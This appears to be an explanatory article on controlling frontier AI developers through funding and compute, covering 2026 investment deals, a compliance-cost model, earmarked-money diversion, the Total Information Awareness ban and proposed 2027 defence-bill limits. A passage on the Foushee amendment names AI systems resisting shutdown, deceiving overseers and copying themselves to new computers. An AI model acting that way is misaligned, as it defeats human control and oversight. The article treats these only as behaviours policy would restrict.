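# Financial control of AI developers and the ways around it

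## What does it mean to govern an AI developer through its funding?

Funding control means withholding money or computing power from an organisation, or attaching conditions to either, to change what the organisation does. In artificial intelligence, its targets are frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the largest. Both have spent more than their customers have paid them and rely on other companies for chips and data centres.

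Funding control is defined partly by its purpose, which is to change how the developer behaves. A bank exercises it by refusing a loan to get a developer to delay a model or admit an outside auditor, but not by refusing because it doubts the loan will be repaid. Ordinary regulation acts on the developer more directly, since a law against a certain kind of training applies however rich the developer is.

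The idea rests on a causal chain that Herrera (2026) describes in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*: finance enables infrastructure, infrastructure influences what AI systems can do, and that capability makes economic gains possible. He argues that whoever controls finance and infrastructure can shape the terms on which others get access. His framework is conceptual and he does not test it on data, so it gives a reason to examine funding but does not show how much pressure funders can exert.

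The controls that matter depend on who is paying. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) describes possible futures in which governments or private investors pay for training. A parliament votes directly on a state project but has little say over a share sale. In 2026, the money behind the large American developers is overwhelmingly private.

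### Who pays for frontier AI

The largest sums of 2026 came from equity, money that investors provide in exchange for part-ownership. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). In February, Amazon had committed $50 billion, and the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank had committed $30 billion each. A further round had brought in its first $11 billion by 6 November, after OpenAI cut its target from at least $30 billion to $15–20 billion.

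Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November. It was the largest such offering on record, at $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and a private sale of shares to technology companies added $26 billion. Google's $10 billion portion of the private sale fulfilled part of an investment it had already promised, according to an Anthropic disclosure reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*.

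Smaller rounds show how wide the pool of investors is. Nairametrics also reported that the Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into a $20 billion round for Elon Musk's xAI, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion in October.

Customers are the second source of funding. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, so its customers nearly covered its running costs. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to documents that Jin describes in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. That one quarter's loss was about as large as the $11 billion that new investors had just wired. If operating losses are a fair guide to cash spent, a refusal by investors would hurt OpenAI much sooner than Anthropic.

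Developers' own revenue claims need some care. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, noted that OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. An annualised figure projects a short recent period over a whole year, so quarterly accounts are a better guide to how badly a developer needs outside money.

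Debt comes third, and at Anthropic much of it comes from suppliers. At the end of June the company owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes, which are loans the lender can swap for shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It also had a $15 billion credit line from banks and could draw up to $77 billion more in convertible notes from Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom. Other lenders finance separate companies that buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. Some equity investments are also funded by debt. SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) discloses that SoftBank borrowed $10 billion on the day it paid OpenAI the first $10 billion of its 2026 commitment, so a bank lending to SoftBank also had a say in whether OpenAI got the money.

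Government contracts are small by comparison. The US Department of Defense capped the agreements it announced with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 at $200 million each. That is little more than one per cent of what Anthropic earned in a single quarter a year later. The remaining source of funding is compute supplied on credit or in exchange for shares.

### Why compute works like funding

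Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity, owned or rented, that a developer uses to train and run its models. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Because so much of a developer's money goes to compute, a supplier can support it just as well by providing compute instead of cash. If a cloud company provides a billion dollars' worth of computing now in exchange for shares, or for payment in five years, the developer can train the same model as it could with a billion dollars in cash.

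In practice, the companies that fund AI developers also supply them with computing power. The US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), studied three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. By January 2025 its staff had counted more than $20 billion of investment in them, plus "substantial non-monetary value exchange". According to a summary of the findings by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the deals required the developers to spend large sums on their partners' cloud services. Part of the cash invested therefore returns to the investor as payment for those services.

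The amounts have since grown much larger. Hindustan Times reported that Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic by the time of the October 2026 filing, and that Anthropic had committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033. Critics call such arrangements circular. The circularity means that one company often decides on both a developer's funding and its computing hardware.

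Compute leaves its provider with more control than cash does. Once an investor has paid cash, the developer can spend it on salaries or lawyers. Rented compute is delivered hour by hour on machines the supplier still owns, so the supplier can stop providing it, within the limits of the contract. Developers reduce this exposure by ordering from several suppliers. According to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*, Anthropic runs on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

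Long-term orders for compute also create a need for future funding. By its November filing, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, The Tech Portal reported. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to meet the coming year's commitments even without the share sale. Later payments depend on money that customers and funders have not yet provided. The total could be lower because some agreements are conditional, but many require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said early in 2026 that misjudging growth by a year could bankrupt the company.

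### What a funder can do

A funder's simplest option is to refuse, as when a legislature declines to vote the money or a cloud company declines to rent out its machines. A refusal changes the developer's behaviour only if the developer cannot find replacement funding, meaning money or compute from another source. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes a message Amodei wrote on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He wrote that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure" and that the sale had strengthened its finances and its resolve. Amodei is an interested party, but the reasoning behind his promise is sound, since a developer with ample money can keep operating after it loses a funder.

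A funder can also attach conditions to its money. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), an FTC staff report, describes the "consultation, control and exclusivity rights" that cloud companies gained through their investments. These commercial conditions protect the investor's return and its cloud business. A funder could instead ask for a safety test, if it wanted one enough to risk losing the deal.

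Shares normally give investors votes, but a developer in demand can sell shares without them. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, Anthropic gave its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. An independent trust elects the majority of the board. The company's strategic business partners mostly hold a class of non-voting shares, and the $26 billion private sale consisted of those shares. Investors who buy them have leverage only through the contract terms they secure before they pay and the prospect that the company will want their money in a later round.

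Finally, a funder can promise a large sum and release it in stages as the recipient meets conditions. At the time of the October filing, Google's remaining $20 billion for Anthropic depended on performance targets, and up to $15 billion more from Amazon was also subject to conditions. A payment schedule alone gives the funder less control. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out three equal payments, totalling $30 billion, due on the calendar dates of 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. Staging gives the funder control over the developer only where the contract lets the funder withhold the next payment if the developer falls short.

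### How money and compute get past a control

People use "off the books" loosely for three arrangements that have little in common legally. The first is off-budget funding, which means resources that a government directs although the legislature has not appropriated them (authorised their spending). For example, a president might persuade a foreign government to put $10 billion into data centres that the president's officials select. The money never enters the treasury, and the legislature never votes on it. American budget documents use "off-budget" more narrowly, for programmes such as Social Security that a statute leaves out of the budget totals. Off-budget funding is ordinarily lawful where a statute allows it, for example by letting an agency accept gifts or by setting up a state investment fund. Without a statute, lawyers can argue over whether officials control the money so closely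 that it already belongs to the government.

A company's obligation is off-balance-sheet when the company has it in substance but does not record it as its own debt. For example, a developer that signs a ten-year lease on a data centre still under construction has promised the rent, but under American accounting rules the lease goes on its balance sheet only when the landlord hands over the building. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from about $50 billion in December, and it disclosed them in its filing. Keeping obligations off the balance sheet is lawful and routine when a company follows the accounting rules and tells its investors about them, but concealing them from investors can be fraud.

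Third-party supply occurs when a restriction covers one kind of transaction and the developer gets the same thing through another. Suppose a government bans chipmakers from selling an advanced processor to a certain developer, but the ban covers only sales. The developer then rents time on identical processors from a cloud company in another country. The rental is lawful, even if the government objects to it, but would be a breach if the rule also covered rentals. A purchase in which someone lies to the seller or the licensing office about who will use the chips is also a breach.

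To address legal workarounds, legislators can tighten the law on gifts and funds, accounting bodies and lenders can demand fuller disclosure, and an export authority can extend its rule from sales to rentals. Breaches of existing rules call for investigators and prosecutors.

### Who holds each control

Six kinds of actor can use these methods, and each has authority over a different part of a developer's supply.

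| Who holds the control | What it can withhold | A condition it can attach |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Public money, through the power of the purse (its authority to decide what public money may be spent on) | A funding rider, a clause in a spending or authorisation law that forbids or conditions a stated use of the money |
| Government buyer | Contracts, and approval to supply government work | Security, testing or permitted-use terms |
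| Investor | New equity | Board seats, votes or performance targets |
| Lender | New loans, or the renewal of old ones | Collateral, or limits on further borrowing |
| Chip or cloud supplier | Hardware, or continued access to rented machines | Minimum spending, exclusivity or rules of use |
| Foreign-investment regulator | Permission for money to cross a border | Reporting duties, or limits on the investor's access to technology |

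The regulator in the last row can stop foreigners from buying into a domestic developer, or stop its own country's investors from funding a developer abroad. The government buyer's power also goes beyond the size of its contracts. In February 2026, during a dispute over the limits Anthropic placed on military use of its models, the Trump administration designated the company a supply chain risk. This designation bars a supplier's products from specified government work on security grounds.

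One company can hold several of these positions. Google is an investor in Anthropic, a lender to it, its cloud supplier, a reseller of Claude and a competitor. These roles give Google a great deal of power in principle, but using it could hurt Google too. The Tech Portal valued Google's and Amazon's stakes at more than $100 billion each at the offering price. If either company cut Anthropic off, it would damage its own holding and put at risk more than $100 billion of promised cloud spending.

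## When does withholding money change what a developer does?

Withholding money changes a developer's behaviour if the developer would lose more by going without the money than by giving in. The model below shows what the loss from going without the money depends on. Its numbers are invented and do not estimate any real company's position.

Suppose a developer raises an amount F each year and one funder supplies a share s of it. The funder wants something, such as a six-month delay to a new model, and will stop paying if the developer refuses. The developer could replace a fraction r of the lost money from other sources. Each replacement dollar would cost it an extra c, perhaps because a new lender charges more interest. Refusing the funder's condition therefore costs the developer:

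L = sF[(1 − r) + rc]

The first term in the brackets is the money the developer never replaces, and the second is the extra cost of the funding that replaces the rest. The developer complies only if compliance costs less than L.

Let F be 100, s be 0.4 and c be 0.1. The funder then supplies 40, and each replacement dollar costs an extra ten cents. If the developer can replace three-quarters of the 40, it loses 10 outright and pays 3 extra for the other 30, so L is 13. If it can replace only a quarter, it loses 30 outright and pays 1 extra for the other 10, so L is 31. A developer that would lose 20 by delaying its model refuses to delay in the first case and complies in the second, although the funder's share is the same in both.

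How easily a developer can replace a funder's money can therefore matter more than how large the funder's share is. A funder supplying 20 can impose a loss of 15.5 if the developer can replace only a quarter of that money, while the funder supplying 40 can impose a loss of only 13 if the developer can replace three-quarters.

### How easily can a developer replace the money?

The model treats r and c as fixed, but both change as other sources run out. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) studies powerful countries that threaten to cut others off from goods or finance. It uses the same compliance rule, in which a target gives in only if doing so leaves it no worse off than losing access would. The paper finds that a country's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply.

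Their formula shows why. When a country withholds the share ω of imports that it controls, the price of the target's imports rises by a factor of (1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)), where the elasticity of substitution σ measures how readily buyers can switch between suppliers. They set σ at 1.78 for financial services, where switching is hard, so losing 85% of supply multiplies the price by about 11 and losing 95% multiplies it by about 47. For ordinary goods they set σ at 6, and the same losses multiply the price by only about 1.5 and 1.8. If funding for AI behaves like financial services, one remaining independent investor or cloud company could make it much easier for a developer to refuse demands.

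Evidence from sanctions suggests how far other lenders replace withdrawn money, and on what terms. Berkowitz, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined large loans that groups of banks made to companies between 1990 and 2023. After the United States imposed financial sanctions on a country, its companies got fewer loans from the United States and the other G7 economies. Chinese lenders made up part of the difference, so r in the model was above zero but below one. The Chinese loans ran for shorter periods, cost more to refinance and carried more covenants, which are promises that restrict what a borrower may do. The borrowers had therefore exchanged one outside influence for another. Those that kept relying on Chinese lenders also disclosed less, so a funder that drives a developer to other backers may then know less about what the developer is doing.

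Replacement also takes time, and a developer that expects trouble can start early. Russia began developing its own payment system and connecting to Chinese ones after Western countries imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) cites this preparation as one reason the much broader financial sanctions of 2022 had a muted effect. Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024) point to other reasons, namely weak enforcement and third countries that helped Russia get round the restrictions. A developer can gain time more simply by holding cash. Anthropic's reserves at the end of September 2026 exceeded its commitments for the following twelve months, so it could have spent most of a year looking for a new funder before running short.

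A funder may not know how large r is, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate it. *Economic coercion and the problem of sanctions-proofing* (Cilizoglu and Bapat, 2020) analyses governments that borrow abroad to withstand sanctions. Some have a friendly state that lends without interest, while others must pay market rates, sometimes high enough to force them to give in. A government without a generous backer may pretend to have one. The money a developer has received is therefore better evidence of its alternatives than the money it has announced. OpenAI's lowered target for its autumn 2026 round shows how far the amounts can differ.

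In the model, each missing dollar also counts as a loss of exactly one dollar, which is too little if the dollar would have paid for something the developer cannot do without. This point comes from resource dependence theory, which explains an organisation's behaviour by its need for things that outsiders control. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) set out the theory and made the concentration and availability of resources central to it. A resource's importance also matters. Suppose each dollar the developer fails to replace costs it three dollars, because a training run stops halfway. Then L in the easier case rises from 13 to 33, and the developer that would have refused the delay accepts it.

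A developer can do more than comply or refuse. *Resource Dependence Theory Part II*, a set of lecture notes, also lists avoiding the demand, reducing reliance on the provider and merging with it. Avoidance is the easiest of these if the funder cannot check the result. For example, a developer that promises more safety testing might relabel tests it already runs, and the funder would then gain little from its leverage.

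### Why a condition on one project can fail

A funder may restrict its money to a particular project instead of threatening to withdraw it. Suppose it gives a developer money for safety research that the developer had already planned to fund itself. The developer can spend the gift on that research and move its own money to training a larger model. An auditor would find that the developer had spent the whole gift as agreed, even though total safety spending had not risen.

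Economists call money fungible when a recipient can make this kind of switch. A developer can get around a prohibition in the same way. If the funder bars the use of its money for military work, the developer can spend that money on salaries and pay for the military work with its own money.

Research on foreign aid offers the best-known tests, because donors often reserve aid for one purpose while the receiving government has its own revenue. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) used annual data from 14 developing countries from 1971 to 1990 to estimate how much government spending in a sector rose with an extra dollar of cheap development loans for that sector. An increase of a full dollar would mean that the government had moved none of its own money elsewhere. If spending rose only as much as it would after an extra dollar of ordinary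 revenue, the restriction had no effect.

Spending on transport and communication rose by 92 cents per dollar of loans, which was statistically indistinguishable from the full dollar. Spending on energy rose by 36 cents, and spending on agriculture did not measurably rise. The results for education varied between tests, though Feyzioglu and his co-authors counted it among the sectors where governments diverted money. They found no evidence that governments had moved the money to defence, as donors had particularly feared.

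They were unsure why transport was different, but suggested two explanations. Transport lenders often required the government to pay a significant part of the cost itself. Roads and similar projects are also large and hard to divide, which leaves a government less room to cut its own contribution. Both explanations would apply better to a data centre than to a research budget. If a funder pays for half of a building that the developer would not otherwise have built, the developer has no existing spending on it to withdraw.

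Later work on health aid disagrees about how much governments divert. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, report an estimate by Lu and colleagues that governments cut their own health spending by at least 43 cents for each extra dollar of health aid. But *Is foreign aid fungible?* presents evidence that estimates are biased when researchers don't separate aid that passes through a government's budget from aid that doesn't. Money that never enters the budget can't show up there as higher spending, so mixing the two kinds of aid can make diversion look larger than it is.

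These studies mostly measure what happens when funding arrives, but a funder that threatens to withdraw needs to know what happens when it ends. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, warn that when aid falls, governments may not restore their own spending at the same rate as they cut it when aid rises. Similarly, a developer that moves its own money out of safety research when a grant arrives may not move it back when the grant ends.

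A funder can avoid the problem by giving more than the developer would have spent. If the developer had planned to spend 20 on safety research, a gift of 30 for that research raises the total by at least 10, provided the developer keeps to the restriction. The funder can also set a condition on the developer's total spending, or forbid an activity no matter who pays for it. *Development partner influence on domestic health financing contributions in Senegal* reports a similar condition on spending, with one health donor saying that the government had to add at least 25% of what the donor provided. Even so, some Senegalese officials believed that the government had cut its own health spending in response to aid, while others denied it.

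Conditions on total spending require a baseline, an estimate of what the recipient would have spent anyway. Feyzioglu and his co-authors explain that last year's budget is a poor baseline if the recipient's income changes sharply from year to year, and that monitoring is even harder with several uncoordinated donors. Frontier developers have both problems. The value of leases that Anthropic had signed but not yet begun grew more than sixfold in the first half of 2026, so a funder could infer little about its spending in one year from its plans the year before.

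### Why funders need to act together

A condition that is too weak when one funder imposes it can work if several do. In the earlier example, where F is 100, suppose two investors supply 40 each. If one refuses to pay, the other helps to replace three-quarters of the missing money, and the developer loses 13. If both refuse, 80 is missing and neither investor can replace the other's share, so suppose the developer can replace only a quarter of it. The developer then loses 60 outright and pays 2 extra for the 20 it replaces, so L is 62. The joint refusal costs it more than twice as much as two separate refusals combined.

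A joint refusal is hard to sustain because, unless a law or a contract binds both investors, each has a reason to fund the developer while the other refuses. A developer short of money will pay more for it, so the investor that supplies it may get a larger stake or a long cloud contract on good terms. This incentive grows as more investors refuse, since the developer will pay the most to the last available source.

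Funders may also want opposite things. Wry and colleagues (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, reviewed the research on resource dependence and found the theory well supported, but complained that scholars had widely neglected the competing demands that outside organisations make. If one investor wants a model delayed for testing and another wants it on sale by the summer, complying with the first may cost the developer the second's money. Because of that potential loss, the first investor's threat to withhold money can fail even when the developer cannot replace that investor.

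### Will the funder carry out the threat?

So far we have assumed the developer is certain the funder will carry out its threat. If it instead puts the probability of a cut-off at p, its expected loss is pL. With L at 31 and compliance costing 20, the developer gives in only if it thinks a cut-off is at least 65% likely. The funder's own losses affect that estimate, because a funder that would suffer badly from a cut-off may not go through with it.

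*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) defines economic power as a country's capacity to harm another more than itself by withdrawing from trade. Its model simulates ending trade between each pair of 80 economies, 3,160 pairs in all. In the median pair, one side lost more than four times as large a share of its economy as the other. Canada or Mexico would lose about a tenth of its economic activity if it stopped trading with the United States, which would lose about one per cent or less. Most of this imbalance comes from size, since the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy.

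The comparison suggests that a giant cloud company could withstand a break better than a developer that rents most of its machines from that company. The cloud company might still prefer to avoid a break. A developer in Anthropic's position could reasonably doubt that Google would risk its shareholding and future cloud revenue over a testing requirement.

Past investment can further weaken a threat to withhold money. Suppose an investor has put 50 into a half-built data centre. It can stop now and recover 10, or pay another 20 to own something worth 40, which nets it 20. Paying leaves it 10 better off than stopping, even though spending 70 to get something worth 40 was a bad investment from the start. A developer that foresees this can ignore a warning that no more money will come.

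The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this kind of expectation a soft budget constraint. He was describing state-owned firms in socialist economies, which overspent because they expected the state to cover their losses. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) reviews the research that grew out of his idea. For a frontier developer, the rescuer could be a government that considers the company strategically important or a supplier that needs it as a customer. Funding control is strongest before either has committed much. An early investor in a company such as Anthropic has less to lose by walking away than a supplier that has since built data centres for it.

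A funder may carry out a threat that hurts its own interests to make its next threat believable. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, found that countries which expect frequent disputes with a target are more willing to impose sanctions on it, even expensive ones. But the target concedes less, because it also cares about its reputation in future disputes. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner argued that allies are reluctant to sanction each other but can win significant concessions when they do. By the same reasoning, a developer might accept a safety condition from a long-standing partner but reject the same condition from a government it expects to keep making demands.

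The public record probably makes funding threats look weaker than they are. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) argues that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede before they begin, so most successes should come at the threat stage. Studies that count only imposed sanctions therefore miss many successes. The same bias can affect the record of AI funding disputes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public after the company held to its limits, but if a developer quietly accepted a funder's terms, the contract might be the only record.

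## Can a legislature stop a government AI programme by refusing to fund it?

A government agency ought to be easier to control through its funding than a company. A developer that one investor turns down can ask another, but an American agency generally cannot raise its own money unless a statute allows it. In the model from the previous section, r, the fraction of lost money the target can replace, would therefore be close to zero. In 2003 Congress cut off funding for a Pentagon research programme called Total Information Awareness, but parts of it carried on with money from the intelligence budget.

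### How Congress refuses money

The Appropriations Clause of the US Constitution forbids anyone to take money out of the Treasury unless a law has appropriated it. For defence, Congress normally passes two kinds of law each year. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy and approves programmes and spending levels, but the money comes from an appropriations act. The draft for fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), opens with "the following sums are appropriated" and then gives an amount for each account, such as $56 billion for Army personnel.

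Many of these accounts are broad, and officials choose what to buy within them. Congress can narrow that choice with a funding rider, which usually begins "none of the funds". Suppose Congress gives the Pentagon $10 billion for research but adds a rider that forbids spending on a particular surveillance system. The Pentagon keeps the full amount, but no official may commit any of it to that system. In American law, such a commitment is an obligation. Signing a contract normally creates one, so an official can break the rider before the Treasury pays anyone.

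The Antideficiency Act makes the rider enforceable. It forbids officials to commit or spend more than Congress has made available, and a rider sets the amount available for the forbidden purpose at zero. An agency that breaks the Act must report the violation to the President and Congress. The official responsible can lose their job, and a knowing and wilful violation is a crime that carries up to two years in prison. No one is publicly known to have been prosecuted under the Act, so officials have less reason to fear prison than harm to their careers or to next year's budget, which they must request from the same committees.

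A rider is also hard for a president to remove. Presidents cannot veto one clause of a bill, so a president who dislikes a limit on military AI has to accept it or reject the whole defence bill. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe the authorisation act as one of the few bills that Congress treats as essential every year. They note that the 2019 version effectively barred the government from using the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE, and that the 2026 version bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's. A ban that names the supplier is easier to apply than a ban on a kind of research, because a purchasing officer can easily tell what is covered.

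### Total Information Awareness

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental research for the Pentagon, set up an Information Awareness Office in January 2002. John Poindexter, a retired admiral known for his part in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s, led the office. It was developing software to search financial, communications and travel records for patterns that might reveal a planned terrorist attack. It also funded machine translation and tools to help senior officials make decisions. DARPA hoped to join these into one prototype within three to five years. Opponents feared that the government would gain access to vast amounts of personal information and would mistake innocent people for terrorists.

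The Pentagon's Pete Aldridge put the programme's cost at $10 million for fiscal 2003, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, counted $112 million. *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a Congressional Research Service report updated in March 2003, explained that Aldridge was counting only the work of joining the tools together. Poindexter's office managed 16 research efforts that could feed into the system, with a combined budget of $137.5 million in fiscal 2003 and $317 million over three years. A ban on the $10 million project alone would have left more than nine-tenths of the office's budget in place.

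The programme had no budget line in law that Congress could delete. DARPA paid for it from a research account covering the whole Defense Department, and the fiscal 2003 defence acts did not mention the programme. Congress began by adopting a provision, proposed by Senator Ron Wyden, that would cut off the money unless the Pentagon, the Attorney General and the Director of Central Intelligence submitted a detailed report by 20 May 2003.

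Congress went further in September, when section 8131 of the defence appropriations act for 2004 barred the use of funds from "this or any other Act" for the programme, which the Pentagon had by then renamed Terrorism Information Awareness. The text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), covered both names, any successor programme and the individual components that DARPA had developed. It applied whichever federal agency was paying, so renaming the project or moving it to another agency would not have been enough to escape the ban.

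But the section exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence" from the ban. Congress described these tools in a classified annex and funded them through the National Foreign Intelligence Program, which held the secret budgets of the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other intelligence bodies. Agencies could deploy the tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

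House and Senate negotiators ordered DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately, but let it keep some of the research. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* counted eight surviving projects, on wargaming, language processing and early warning of biological events. DARPA had requested $51.2 million for them, about 30% of its request for the whole office. The negotiators declared that these projects were not part of the banned programme, Total Information Awareness, although DARPA's budget documents had listed at least one of the wargaming projects as part of the planned system. The decision about which projects belonged to the programme was therefore partly political.

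In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two central pieces of the programme had moved to a research office at NSA headquarters. He said in a Democracy Now! interview, *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*, that the new sponsor had renamed the projects to conceal what they were. The prototype meant to tie everything together became "Basketball", and a set of analysis tools called Genoa II became "Topsail". Some of the same contractors continued the work.

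Congress had openly permitted at least some classified work of this kind, through an exception in the published law. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) quoted Senator Daniel Inouye saying, in the week of the decision, that surviving classified data-mining programmes had safeguards for citizens' civil liberties and that the negotiators had agreed to let the effort continue. The newsletter also described a similar programme that the intelligence agencies were already running separately, so a careful reader in 2003 could have known that the government had not given up data mining.

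That reader could not have known which of Poindexter's projects had survived in the intelligence budget, who ran them or what they were now called. Wyden, who had helped lead the campaign against the programme, asked intelligence officials about it at a public Senate hearing in February 2006. John Negroponte and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, said they did not know. Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, offered to answer in closed session.

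Whether the transfer was legal depends on the annex, which was secret, so the public could not check. If the annex described the work that became Basketball and Topsail, Congress had paid for that work, and members with access to it could have known. If it did not, the agencies were spending money on components of a banned programme, which section 8131 prohibited. Harris did not establish that the NSA had used the tools on Americans. Poindexter's former deputy, Robert Popp, told him that this had not happened under the original programme, but that he could not speak for what the NSA did on its own.

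The ban closed the office, ended projects such as one to identify people by the way they walk, and limited where agencies could use the remaining tools. But it did not end work on the core system, and it made that work harder to monitor. Before the ban, Poindexter had described his plans in speeches, and DARPA had invited contractors to conferences about them. David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center called the closure "a positive first step" at the time, but warned that it would drive the government's data mining underground.

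### The bans proposed for fiscal 2027

Valerie Foushee, a Democratic representative from North Carolina, proposed a much wider funding ban in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33 Offered by Mrs. Foushee* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would add the ban to the NDAA for fiscal 2027. It would bar the Pentagon from using its funds to buy, develop or operate any advanced AI system that the Secretary of Defense had found to pose an unacceptable risk to human control. Any system with a demonstrated ability to resist shutdown would count as posing such a risk. The Secretary would have a year to set the criteria and tests for these findings, and developers could respond before he made one.

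Another clause would apply without any finding by the Secretary. It covers advanced systems that are designed to resist shutdown without human authorisation, that show they can do so, or that could do so through "reasonably foreseeable use or modification". The resistance would not have to succeed. The clause treats several other behaviours the same way, including systems deceiving the people in charge, copying themselves to new computers and substantially improving their own abilities. Foushee would also forbid spending on AI for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if police did it, and on systems that would enable autonomous use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

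The definition of an advanced system is also broad, covering any system whose training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about three times that many. A current model that can write and run code could probably copy itself to another computer if somebody modified it to do so. On a literal reading, the ban might cover most of the general-purpose models that the Pentagon could buy. A purchasing officer who wanted one would have a strong reason to read "reasonably foreseeable" narrowly.

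Filing an amendment does not guarantee a vote on it. House members filed more than 1,300 amendments to the bill, and the Rules Committee chose which ones the House could consider. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House rejected the committee's first plan for the debate in June. It accepted a second plan, allowing 320 amendments, in July and passed the bill 216 to 212. The AI measure that MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* highlighted in the passed bill was milder than Foushee's. It would set up a programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department.

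Some members preferred a direct rule to a funding ban. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33 Offered by Mr. Barrett* would amend the permanent law governing the armed forces to require the Secretary to prohibit autonomous weapons from using AI in offensive lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment". Such a rule would apply regardless of which account pays for the weapon, and Congress would not have to renew it each year.

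The Senate Armed Services Committee took a similar approach after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) says the committee's text would essentially ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons or apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The text would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The committee approved the bill in June by 18 votes to 9.

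The bill then stalled over matters that had little to do with AI. On 14 July a motion to begin debating it failed in the Senate, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60. MeriTalk reported that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had cited military action involving Iran and the overall level of spending. Attaching an AI limit to a bill that Congress considers essential makes the limit more likely to become law, but it also means that disputes over the rest of the bill can hold the limit up.

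| Proposal | What it would do | Progress by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foushee amendment | Bar Pentagon spending on AI that resists shutdown, and on certain surveillance and weapons systems | Filed in the House; not law |
| Barrett amendment | Require human judgment when autonomous weapons use AI in offensive lethal force | Filed in the House; not law |
| House bill | Create a system for reporting AI incidents | Passed by the House; not law |
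| Senate committee text | Restrict AI in lethal force, nuclear launch and domestic monitoring | Approved in committee, stalled in the full Senate; not law |

Congress had therefore enacted none of these measures when it returned from the November elections. Since fiscal 1977 it has finished the authorisation act an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, or mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the authorisation and the defence appropriations were still unresolved. In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine said he expected Congress to settle the two together. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*.

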